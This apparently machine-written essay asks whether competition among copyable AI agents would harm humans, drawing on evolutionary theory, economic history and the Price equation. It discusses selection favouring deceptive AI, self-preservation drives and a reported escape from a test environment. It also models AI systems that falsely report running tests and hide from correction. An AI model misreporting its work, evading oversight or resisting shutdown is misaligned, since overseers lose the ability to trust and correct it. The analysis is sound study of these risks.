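# Would competition among more capable agents still turn out well for humans?

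## The question and the ideas it rests on

The question is whether competition will still turn out well for humans once some of the competitors are artificial agents, more capable than any human and easy to copy. One might naturally expect that it probably will, because it has turned out well so far. Over a few billion years, organisms that left more descendants displaced those that left fewer, and this competition produced humans, with their eyes, brains and language. In the last few centuries, competition among firms, states and ideas has accompanied a huge rise in life expectancy, output per worker and scientific knowledge.

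In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom (2004) called the lesson the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. The label is a bit unkind, because there is a decent case for the view. Bostrom himself grants that complexity, knowledge and consciousness have grown through genes, ideas and technologies, even though these have little in common. The prosperity of the last two centuries also contradicted the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to drag wages back down. Anyone who expects competition among more capable agents to turn out differently therefore needs to explain what has changed.

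Bostrom makes two objections. The first is that the record may be luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before anything intelligent appeared. Any observers would still be on one of the lucky planets and see an unbroken run of success in their past, so they could learn very little about the odds from it. This objection seems strong for the origin of intelligence but much weaker for prosperity. People existed long before living standards rose, so the last two centuries didn't have to go well for there to be observers today.

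He also objects that even a robust trend can stop, and he builds the rest of the paper on this objection. He doesn't predict that it will stop. He thinks nobody has strong reason to believe that future conditions will favour the kinds of beings people care about, or that they won't, so agnosticism fits the evidence better than confidence.

### Selection, and why fitness isn't merit

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. The members of a population differ from one another (variation). Offspring resemble their parents (inheritance). And some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others. Where all three hold, the mix of variants changes over time. That process is selection, and the rate at which a variant spreads in a given environment is its fitness. (Lewontin's original wording has fitness itself passing from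 parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is stricter than necessary: if tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, height will evolve even if being tall makes no difference a generation later.)

The peppered moth is the textbook case of natural selection. It has a pale form and a dark form, and the colour is inherited. Dark moths became common during the industrial revolution and have declined rapidly since 1970. The standard explanation is that birds eat whichever moths stand out against the bark, which were the pale ones when soot darkened it and the dark ones once the air became cleaner. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) set out to defend this explanation against recent sceptics in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*.

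Selection can transform a population without changing many of its members, as it did in American retail in the 1990s. Stores differed in how productive their workers were, and new branches of national chains copied the methods of existing ones, which is a kind of inheritance. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all the growth in labour productivity came from new, more productive stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. New branches of large chains replacing single-store businesses accounted for a disproportionate part of that growth. The sector improved a great deal, while the typical surviving store hardly improved.

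The three conditions don't require genes, or even life. Lewontin describes experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a test tube, given raw materials and an enzyme to copy them. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, its share still rises. Godfrey-Smith adds that the variation need not be random, and that biology makes no theoretical distinction between natural and artificial selection. A company that decides which AI model to copy and which to retire is therefore doing some selecting, in this minimal sense, though its choices may not have the same results as selection in the wild.

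Something can spread without being good. In the RNA experiments, one mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical in the tube, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter in one environment but not a better molecule. Lewontin counts cancer as selection too, since tumour cells reproduce faster than their neighbours and eventually crowd them out. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germ would have proved fitter, but nobody would call the outcome good.

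The shops look different because customers did much of the selecting, so a store had to offer something they wanted. Market competition probably has a good reputation in large part because the people whose welfare is at stake often have some say in what gets copied.

### Agents that optimise and agents that copy

An optimising agent is a system that chooses its actions to score highly on some goal. A person, a firm, a state or an AI system can be one. Bacteria undergo selection but do not choose anything in this sense, while an AI system could be a very good optimiser with no history of selection.

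A copyable agent is one that its owner (or the agent itself) can duplicate for the cost of the hardware it runs on. AI systems are the obvious example. The other example in the literature is an emulated brain, or "upload", which is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Humans take about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, whereas a copy starts out identical to the original. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

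### How humans could lose

There are at least three ways in which more capable competitors could harm humans, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Selection could change what AI systems are like. If companies keep copying whichever systems get results, and deceiving people sometimes gets results, then deceptive systems may spread even though nobody set out to build them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) calls such systems selfish, by which he means that they behave in ways that spread their own kind or their influence at the expense of humans, whatever motives they have, if any.

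Firms and states could also stop needing people, even if no AI system behaves badly. Managers hand over tasks and then decisions because AI is cheaper and more reliable, and Hendrycks expects the companies and countries that resist to lose out to those that don't. Today even a ruthless person has a reason to treat people well, because he depends on them to get things done. An organisation run and staffed by AI systems would lack that reason.

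Humans could also lose land, energy and materials to agents that grow faster, even if those agents are neither hostile nor clever. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a 2026 announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research of a paper by one of its biologists and two colleagues, gives the example of rabies, a very simple virus that manipulates far more intelligent mammals. The announcement adds that AI systems and people draw on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive.

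These are worth keeping apart because an answer to one may not address the others. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, picking the docile ones, so even fierce competition between companies need not make the systems selfish. Even if they are right and AI systems are docile, there could still be no employer who wants to hire a human.

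"Outcompeted" can also mean two things. Bostrom worries that what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake, might be outcompeted by agents that sacrifice both for efficiency. The eudaemonic agents could lose their resources and die out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth keeps falling.

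These outcomes can be far apart. Godfrey-Smith considers two types of organism, one of which splits in two every day and the other every two days. If a population starts with one of each, after twenty days it has about a million of the fast type and about a thousand of the slow. The slow type has multiplied a thousandfold, but its share of the population has fallen from half to about a tenth of one percent.

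Bostrom considers that a disaster, because the fast growers use up matter and energy that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. The outcome might still be benign in a more modest sense, which requires only that competition leave humans alive, better off and able to pursue what they value. Humans with a small and shrinking share of a vastly larger economy could meet that standard, and Bostrom allows that robots with no inner life might benefit eudaemonic agents by enlarging the total. But whoever owns a thousandth of everything has to count on the owners of the rest not to take it, and Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could prevent that in the long run.

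### The same prediction without selection

Instrumental convergence is another reason to expect AI systems to hold on to existence and power, and it is easy to confuse with the argument about selection. It is the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources, because an agent can't achieve much once it is switched off, and for most purposes it can achieve more with extra money or computing power. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside to concentrate on selection, but they quote the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that AI systems would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their builders explicitly made them otherwise.

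Selection requires a population, copying and time, while instrumental convergence requires only one optimising agent that can plan. An AI system's resistance to shutdown therefore isn't by itself evidence that selection produced it. The two also call for different remedies, since strict human control over copying might limit selection but would do little about a single powerful system with a badly chosen goal.

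In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that today's systems have goals of the relevant kind. He argues that the goals people program into software are narrow and depend on context, that there is no self behind them to preserve, and that a system does nothing when nobody is asking it anything. Readers objected that AI agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and cited an incident in which a system running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Omohundro's argument depends on an agent working out what its goal requires, and doesn't obviously depend on a sense of self. Boudry's objection is therefore stronger against systems that do short, isolated tasks than against agents that companies leave running on long ones.

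### From Butler to PNAS

The worry about selection is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863 Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He expected machines to keep humans as domestic animals and treat them kindly, since machines would need people to build and repair them, at least until they could reproduce by themselves. He then recommended destroying every machine immediately, though it is hard to tell how much of the letter is a joke. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, also covers George Eliot, who in 1879 imagined intelligent machines without consciousness replacing humanity, a possibility that Bostrom took up in 2004. Boudry and Friederich complain that many early predictions relied on the mistaken idea that evolution progresses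 towards perfection. In 2023 Hendrycks avoided that idea and argued from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They separated "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide which systems reproduce (domestication, in Boudry and Friederich's terms), from "ecosystem" scenarios, where humans have lost that control and selection is feral. Boudry replied in PNAS that they had overstated how close the danger is. In July Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a system had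 become evolvable enough to need controls.

Several kinds of evidence bear on who is right, but none is a direct test. History shows how competition has affected people, but the competitors have never included agents that can be copied. Mathematical and economic models can include such agents, but only by assuming how they behave. Philosophers of biology dispute how closely selection among AI systems resembles natural selection. Experimenters have let simple programs evolve and have set groups of AI agents to compete or cooperate, in worlds much smaller than the real one. The AI systems now in use give some indication of what companies and users select for while humans still do most of the copying.

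## What history shows about competition and human welfare

For most of history, competition increased the number of humans far more than it improved their lives. Living standards began to rise substantially only about two centuries ago, and for different reasons from those that gave humans their brains. "Competition has turned out well" therefore combines several claims, each of which needs its own explanation. A good explanation should also cover the cases in which similar competition left people or animals sicker, fewer or extinct.

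### Brains, culture and cooperation

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so it must have brought large benefits. In *Unified Growth Theory*, the economist Galor (2024) suggests that these might have come from better tools, which let people hunt more efficiently and live in more habitats. In his account, the extra food supported more people, and those whose traits suited them to inventing and using tools tended to leave more descendants, who made even better tools.

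Most of what people know comes from other people. Someone can learn in an afternoon a technique that took generations to work out, then improve it slightly before passing it on. This process, called cumulative culture, lets knowledge grow much faster than brains evolve. Larger populations help it grow. Galor points out that they have more potential inventors and more demand for inventions, support more specialists, and spread new techniques faster.

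None of this works if people mostly rob each other. One reason they often don't is kinship. The biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains and *r* is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so the gene can spread through help between them if the recipient gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper gives up. Robert Trivers added reciprocity, which can work between strangers. In the simplest model, helping leaves the helper better off if *wb* > *c*, where *w* is the probability that the two will meet again and the other will return the favour. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3, that probability has to be above one in three.

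Neither mechanism gives an agent any reason to help someone who is unrelated to it and has nothing to offer. Humans were also the more capable newcomers when human intelligence evolved, so that history is mostly evidence that competition goes well for the most capable competitor. It gives little reason to expect that competition would go well for humans if other agents were more capable.

### The escape from the subsistence limit

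For thousands of years, human ingenuity didn't make people rich. Galor estimates that the world's population grew roughly 400-fold, from about 2.4 million around 10,000 BCE, when farming began, to close to a billion by the start of the nineteenth century. Yet in his view a fifteenth-century English farmer lived much as a Mayan peasant or an ancient Greek herder did. One newborn in four died before its first birthday, and life expectancy rarely exceeded forty.

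Malthus explained why average income stayed close to the subsistence limit, the point at which it only just covers what a person needs to stay alive. Income per person grows at roughly the growth rate of the economy minus that of the population. When somebody found a better way to farm, there was more food per head, so people had more children and fewer of them died. But good land was scarce, so each additional person added less to the harvest, and the population grew until food per head was back where it started. Societies with better technology therefore ended up with larger populations but not higher average incomes.

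In Galor's account, the escape depended on education. Population and technology had been speeding each other up for thousands of years, and during the Industrial Revolution technology began to change so fast that workers needed some schooling to keep up. Higher wages let parents afford more children, but educated children earned more, which was a reason to have fewer and spend more on each. At first the higher wages mattered more, so families had more children and also educated them a bit more. The population surged, though not quite as fast as technology improved. As industrialisation went on, the return on education kept rising, and eventually birth rates fell sharply even though people were getting richer.

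From then on, population growth no longer absorbed most of the gains. Income per person worldwide has risen fourteen-fold in two centuries, or about 1.3% a year, and life expectancy has more than doubled.

The theory also covers people who gained much less from global competition. Trade led industrial economies to specialise in goods that take skill to make, which gave parents there more reason to educate their children. It led many other economies to specialise in goods that unskilled workers could produce. Demand for education stayed low there and birth rates stayed high, which in Galor's view prolonged their stagnation. Whether competition enriched ordinary people seems to have depended a lot on whether it made their skills valuable.

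The more speculative part of Galor's theory is that selection also changed people's attitudes to education. His best evidence is family records from Quebec covering nearly half a million descendants of European settlers between 1608 and 1800. Settlers with a moderate number of children had more descendants after four generations than the most fertile settlers, because their children were likelier to survive, marry and learn to read. This is decent evidence that investing in children led to more descendants. It's weaker evidence that an inherited inclination to invest in children spread, since prosperous parents can pass on money and connections without passing on any such inclination.

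Bostrom puts more weight on the limits to human reproduction. A couple can have only about one child a year, and most people want far fewer children than they could have. Women among the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, have nine on average. On his account, living standards could rise because people don't want what would now maximise their descendants, and because children take so long to grow up. This is compatible with Galor, who explains why parents chose small families. Bostrom adds that nothing guarantees people will keep choosing them, and agents that can copy themselves could reverse the rise in living standards.

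### What rulers conceded for soldiers

Rulers who competed with other rulers needed people to grow food, pay taxes and fight. Those people could bargain because they could work badly, hide their income or desert, so rulers had reason to concede welfare and rights. This effect is plausible but hard to quantify, and taxes on the rich are one of the better measures available.

The political scientist Kenneth Scheve says in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that income tax rates on high earners never exceeded 10% before 1914. In countries that raised mass armies for the First World War, he says, top rates rose above 70% during and immediately after the war.

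Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, collected top income tax rates for 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Mobilising for a mass war was associated with a top rate about 17 percentage points higher when they compared each country with itself over time, and about 15 points higher when they controlled for its previous rate instead. Giving all men the vote had no such effect, which counts against the view that the poor used elections to raise taxes on the rich. In Britain, the total tax burden on an income of £10,000 rose from 8% in 1913 to 42.5% in 1918, while the burden on an income of £100 rose from 5.4% to 9.9%. In Canada, the finance minister still rejected an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced income tax legislation in July, as unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth".

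Scheve and Stasavage think people came to see heavy taxes on the rich as fair compensation for what the state was asking of everyone else. They don't think financial need forced governments to impose these taxes, since the countries in the deepest financial trouble weren't the ones that taxed the rich. They also don't describe the taxes as a bargain between rulers and soldiers. This matters because a belief about fairness could outlast the need for soldiers, although this one doesn't seem to have lasted very well. Appeals to equal sacrifice faded in the decades after the world wars, and top rates came down.

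A government's need for soldiers didn't always lead to concessions. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) used data on up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Being needed also put people in danger. The First World War killed around ten million soldiers, many of whom fought only because their governments had conscripted them.

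The effect may also belong to a particular period. Scheve and Stasavage argue that railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies, and that precise long-range weapons have since made such armies less useful. Their earlier paper *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) had already limited their argument to wars that a substantial part of the population has to fight. In a passage quoted by Michigan Radio, they expected future wars to involve far fewer people, and therefore fewer demands to share the burden.

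### Rulers who could live off oil

If rulers share power because they need their people, then rulers who don't need their people should share less of it. Oil provides a test, because an oilfield employs few workers and can fund a government that barely taxes anyone.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where exports were about 45% of GDP, would score 1.5 points lower because of it on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test whether a state's fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, the year and whether it was one of the advanced industrial countries in the OECD.

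Ross found that exports of metals and other minerals, like oil exports, were associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. This makes it less likely that the problem is dependence on raw materials in general. Farming employs many more people for a given value of exports, and most of the money goes to private individuals rather than the state.

He also tried to work out how oil has its effect. States that raised more of their revenue by taxing incomes, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and allowing for this shrank the apparent effect of oil by 17%, although the link with taxes faded once he looked more than a year ahead. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, and ethnic tension didn't explain why. Both findings fit the idea that oil lets a government buy off or suppress demands it would otherwise have to meet.

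One weakness in Ross's evidence is that oil states might differ from other states in some lasting way that has nothing to do with oil. A standard precaution is to use country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, the oil result was no longer statistically significant, as he reports in a footnote. Neither were most of his other results, so countries may not have changed enough in 27 years for this method to detect much.

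In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil keeps countries authoritarian. They assembled data going back to 1800, used country fixed effects and found no such general tendency. They also followed 53 states that relied on natural resources and concluded that only eight might have become less democratic as a result.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data but got a different answer by allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980. They based this on the industry's history. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced in non-Western countries. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and began collecting the money themselves.

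Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. The later effect remained after controlling for country fixed effects. Andersen and Ross also reject the inference from the 53 states, because nobody can tell whether oil held a country back without comparing it with countries that had none.

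Andersen and Ross seem to have the stronger argument. Oil had little effect while foreign companies took the profits and a large effect once governments did, as one would expect if oil harms democracy by making governments independent of their people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Ross was defending his own thesis and the years after 1980 were unusual, with the Soviet bloc collapsing and democracy spreading to many countries in a short time. Oil also seems to do little harm where democracy is already secure, as in Norway.

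Many oil states kept taxes low and spent heavily on their citizens, partly to head off demands for accountability. So people can live well even when the state has little need of their work. But they do so at the discretion of a government that mostly wants them to stay quiet and still has some reason to fear unrest.

### Farming spread because farmers won

The spread of farming may be the clearest case of competition leaving people worse off. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that nobody chose it. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

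Archaeologists use adult height, estimated from skeletons, as a rough measure of health because it depends partly on childhood nutrition and illness. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a survey of the evidence, cites a systematic review that found people getting shorter in 14 separate analyses, from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. The decline was especially large in South Asia; *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* estimates it at about 9 cm for men.

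Bones from early farming communities also have more signs of disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the changes to a higher risk of famine, a narrower diet and the infections that come with living in permanent settlements. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 skeletons of foragers and farmers from Central and Southeast Europe and describe stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

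*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* combined skeletal measurements with ancient DNA and found signs of relatively poor health among early European farmers, even after accounting for the possibility that they were genetically predisposed to be shorter than the foragers they displaced.

However, farming can't explain the whole decline in body size, and it affected some populations much more than others. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites, spanning 25,000 years. According to Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023), people in some regions, where the ability to digest milk as an adult had spread, grew larger between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago. *Dairying and the evolution and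 consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that in many regions bodies had begun to shrink before farming arrived. Assadi's argument still holds if farming spread because it helped communities hold territory, whether or not it made their members healthier.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. The geographer Jared Diamond once called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. This seems right about the overall result, though individual steps may have looked sensible. A hungry family could have willingly planted a field without knowing that its descendants would be unable to go back to foraging.

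Whether competition turned out well for humans depends a good deal on the period considered. A defender of competition could reply that farming led to dense populations, which on Galor's account led to the Industrial Revolution. That may well be true, but it took about 12,000 years, too long to benefit the hundreds of generations who lived on worse food in the meantime.

### Horses, large animals and gorillas

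American horses did well out of industrialisation at first. Railways created work for them hauling goods to and from stations, and the number of horses and mules rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. It peaked at around 26 million in the 1910s. Cars, lorries and tractors then replaced them, because engines did the job more cheaply, even though horses could pull as much as ever. By 1960 only about 3 million were left. The United States now has roughly 7 million horses, most of which people keep for riding, racing and shows.

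People have protections that horses never had. They can retrain, own property and vote, and businesses need them as customers. So the fate of horses isn't a forecast for humans, though some writers fear "gradual disempowerment", in which people would lose these protections bit by bit as AI took over their work. The fate of horses does undermine one common argument for optimism, that machines have always created new work so far, because the same argument would have looked good for horses in 1900.

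Animals that people didn't need for work often fared worse. After humans arrived, Australia and South America each lost more than four in five of their genera of large mammals, and North America lost about seven in ten. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about one in five. Researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed to these losses. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, because people arrived only around 1300, when the climate was fairly stable. The moa, a group of large flightless birds, died out there within about two centuries, though there's no reason to think the hunters wanted them gone.

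The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws a closer comparison that he calls the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the lineage that became human. Humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Both gorilla species are critically endangered, although hardly anyone wishes them harm. Russell worries that people might put themselves in the same position by building machines more intelligent than they are.

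Unlike people developing AI agents, gorillas didn't design humans, test them or decide how many to make. The comparison is therefore better evidence about what a large gap in ability can do than about whether people would let such a gap develop without safeguards. More hopefully, the number of mountain gorillas has grown since the 1980s to over a thousand because people decided to protect them. But this recovery depended on what humans happened to value, which the gorillas couldn't influence.

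### Only survivors can inspect the record

Bostrom's point about lucky planets is an example of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can look back. On an optimistic view, intelligence evolves on nearly every planet where life begins, while on a pessimistic view it evolves on only one in a thousand. A randomly chosen planet with life would be about a thousand times as likely to have a record of progress up to intelligence if the optimistic view were true. But observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so they would find such a record under either view, and finding it shouldn't change how probable they think each view is.

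Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they hold that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers, which would favour the optimistic view. Bostrom also allows that considering the details of evolution might get around the problem. For example, observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they needn't share their planet with clever crows and octopuses, whose lineages split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. So the repeated evolution of problem-solving is some evidence that it wasn't a fluke, but it isn't evidence that competition among more capable agents will go well for humans.

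The discount is much smaller for economic history because observers already existed before incomes rose. Economists can also compare countries that grew early with countries that grew late, while nobody can make a similar comparison between planets.

Some of the bias remains, because nobody could look back from a world in which war or disease had killed everyone. Human survival is therefore poor evidence about how close humans came to extinction. The absence of a war that killed a billion people is more reassuring, because such a war would have left plenty of witnesses. Written history has a milder form of the same bias, since peoples wiped out by competition left few accounts of it.

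The small size of the economic record is a bigger problem. Many countries have become rich, but they traded with one another and copied one another's technology, so modern growth is closer to one event than to many independent ones. Modern growth has also lasted less than 2% of the time since farming began.

### What the good cases share

Competition was good for people when the competitors gained from having capable, willing humans on their side. Early toolmakers gained from skilled companions who would return a favour. Industrial firms needed workers who could read, which gave parents a reason to educate their children. Governments that fought mass wars needed millions of people to accept enormous sacrifices. People fared worse where this condition was weak or missing. Farming communities beat foragers through greater numbers rather than better health, and rulers with oil revenue could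 govern with little work or consent from their citizens.

"Willing" matters in this condition because being needed is not enough by itself. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on labour, and slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships to supply it. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people find them useful, and most live in miserable conditions. After the Black Death, workers were scarce across Europe. Many in the west got higher wages, while lords in much of the east eventually responded by tying peasants to the land. Scarce workers gained most where they could leave, or where they did work that is hard to extract by force.

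This may be too cynical, since people also look after those who can do nothing for them. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire while plantations still depended on it, and modern states support people who will never work or fight. Assadi also grants that deliberate choices have shaped history for centuries at a time, and that many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power.

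This means that human welfare doesn't depend only on usefulness. But Assadi suspects that such freedom is a product of unusual times. People today have far more than they need to survive, and technology has changed too fast for competition to eliminate uncompetitive habits. Generosity also protects people only while those in power stay generous.

History gives some reason to trust competition as long as firms and states do better with capable, willing people than without them. No society has yet been able to get better work from machines than from people in nearly every job. Oil states perhaps come closest, but even they needed people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the palace.

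## When selection is strong enough to shape what agents are like

Companies already choose which AI systems to copy, which is selection in Lewontin's minimal sense. But selection can be too weak to change what the systems are like. Its strength depends on a few quantities, which the Price equation helps separate.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price showed that any change in the average level of a trait has two parts. Some members of a population leave more copies than others, and copies can differ from their parents. In symbols:

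Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*wδ*)

Here *z* is the amount of the trait a member has, and Δz̄ is the change in the average of *z* from one round of copying to the next. Relative fitness, *w*, is the number of copies a member leaves divided by the average number, and *δ* is the difference between a copy's *z* and its parent's.

The first part, the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and zero if the trait makes no difference to copying or every member has the same amount of it. The second part, the transmission term, is the average change in the trait from parent to copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

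*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation in a few lines that are mostly bookkeeping. The equation applies to AI systems as well as to organisms, but it can't predict anything without numerical values for its terms.

AI developers can change the first term by choosing which systems to copy, and the second by retraining a system before copying it. Dog breeders can mostly change only the first, by choosing which dogs have puppies.

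### Selection against correction

Suppose that 10% of AI systems cut corners, for example by reporting that they ran tests they skipped. This makes them look faster, so companies make 1.05 copies of them for every copy of a careful system. Let *z* be 1 for a system that cuts corners and 0 for a careful one, so the average of *z* is the share of systems that cut corners. In the first round, the selection term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 / 1.005, or about 0.0045, where 1.005 is the average number of copies. The share rises from 10% to about 10.45%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

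The ratio of corner-cutting systems to careful ones grows by 5% every round. It starts at one to nine and reaches one to one after about 45 rounds (ln 9 / ln 1.05). After another 45 rounds, nine systems in ten cut corners.

Now suppose that in each round developers catch 2% of the corner-cutters and retrain them to be careful. If the share is *p* in one round, then in the next it is

0.98 × 1.05*p* / (1 + 0.05*p*)

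If developers correct 2% of corner-cutters each round, the corner-cutters' share stops changing when 0.98 × 1.05 = 1 + 0.05*p*, which gives *p* = 0.58, still a majority. At that point selection adds about 1.2 percentage points per round and retraining removes the same amount. Corner-cutting eventually dies out if developers correct a fraction *c* above about 4.8%, because 1.05 × (1 − *c*) is then below 1.

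Scrapping corner-cutting systems works less well than retraining them, because each retrained system also adds to the number of careful ones. If developers delete 2% of corner-cutters each round, the rest still multiply 2.9% faster than careful systems. They make up half the population after about 77 rounds, and their share keeps growing.

All this assumes that training never turns careful systems into corner-cutters. If it does so to 1% of them each round, correcting 10% of corner-cutters per round still leaves about 14% of systems cutting corners.

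A worse problem is corner-cutting that developers can't detect. Suppose one system in a thousand cuts corners this way, and developers go on correcting 2% of the visible corner-cutters each round. The hidden corner-cutters grow by 5% a round and everything else by 2.9%, so the hidden kind makes up half the population after about 340 rounds and eventually nearly all of it. If developers correct 10% instead, the hidden kind reaches half after only about 140 rounds, because correction removes its strongest competitors, much as an antibiotic helps resistant bacteria spread by killing the others.

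Hiding probably cancels some of the advantage of cutting corners. If it cancels most of it, so that hidden corner-cutters spread only 1% faster than careful systems, the hidden ones die out when developers correct 2% of visible corner-cutters. But they take over when developers correct more than about 3.8%. Whatever the level of correction, careful systems can win only if hiding slows the spread of corner-cutters by more than cutting corners speeds it up.

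How much selection shapes agents depends heavily on the size of the advantage and the number of rounds. Agents that visibly cut corners and go uncorrected take about 220 rounds to grow from 10% to half of the population with a 1% advantage, but only six with a 50% advantage. The time this takes also depends on how often companies copy systems. Forty-five rounds, for example, take about six weeks if they copy daily and 45 years if they copy once a year.

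How accurately agents are copied matters because losing a trait by accident has the same effect as developers correcting it. If one in twenty copies of a corner-cutting agent happens to come out careful, corner-cutting dies out even if developers do nothing.

Correction has to keep pace with copying and reach every variant. If companies copy systems weekly but inspect them once a year, the ratio of corner-cutters to careful systems grows more than twelvefold between inspections. Each inspection would then have to fix about 92% of the corner-cutters to make them die out, whereas fixing 4.8% each time is enough if companies correct systems every week.

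### Too few rounds and too loose copying?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI risk writer Yudkowsky (2007) used the Price equation to argue that competition among things that copy themselves often leads to very little evolution. He was answering the claim that selection is as hard to escape as gravity wherever resources are limited and competitors pass on their traits. He thought this claim left out the important question of how much selection there is.

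Firms compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new firms. But a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, because so much depends on who runs it. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, selection can accumulate over four generations at most. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage therefore stays intact for the 768 generations that Yudkowsky thinks it needs to spread, and later genes can build on it. He estimated that firms had been through ten generations at most.

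Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky compares this to short-lived stars disappearing from the night sky. The stars that remain don't pass their longevity on to new stars. He thinks human intelligence produces the complex features of firms, and selection adds only a little.

He also considered tiny self-copying machines, which could copy themselves exactly for thousands of generations. Their designers could encrypt the instructions so that a single error would scramble them completely. The machines would then pass on almost no variation, so the covariance would be close to zero. Selection also needs many rounds in which new copies replace old ones, and the machines would run out of material after a few generations.

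Hendrycks takes the opposite view of AI on both points. He argues that the number of generations matters, not their length, and he imagines AI systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. He also argues that inheritance needs only some similarity between successive versions. Even when a company trains a model from scratch, it largely reuses the design, data and training methods of earlier models.

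He is right that selection can work with loose copying, but the looseness still matters because it affects the transmission term. In the example above, losing the trait in one copy in twenty cancelled a 5% advantage. So a slightly advantageous trait may not spread even when copies are similar enough for selection to happen.

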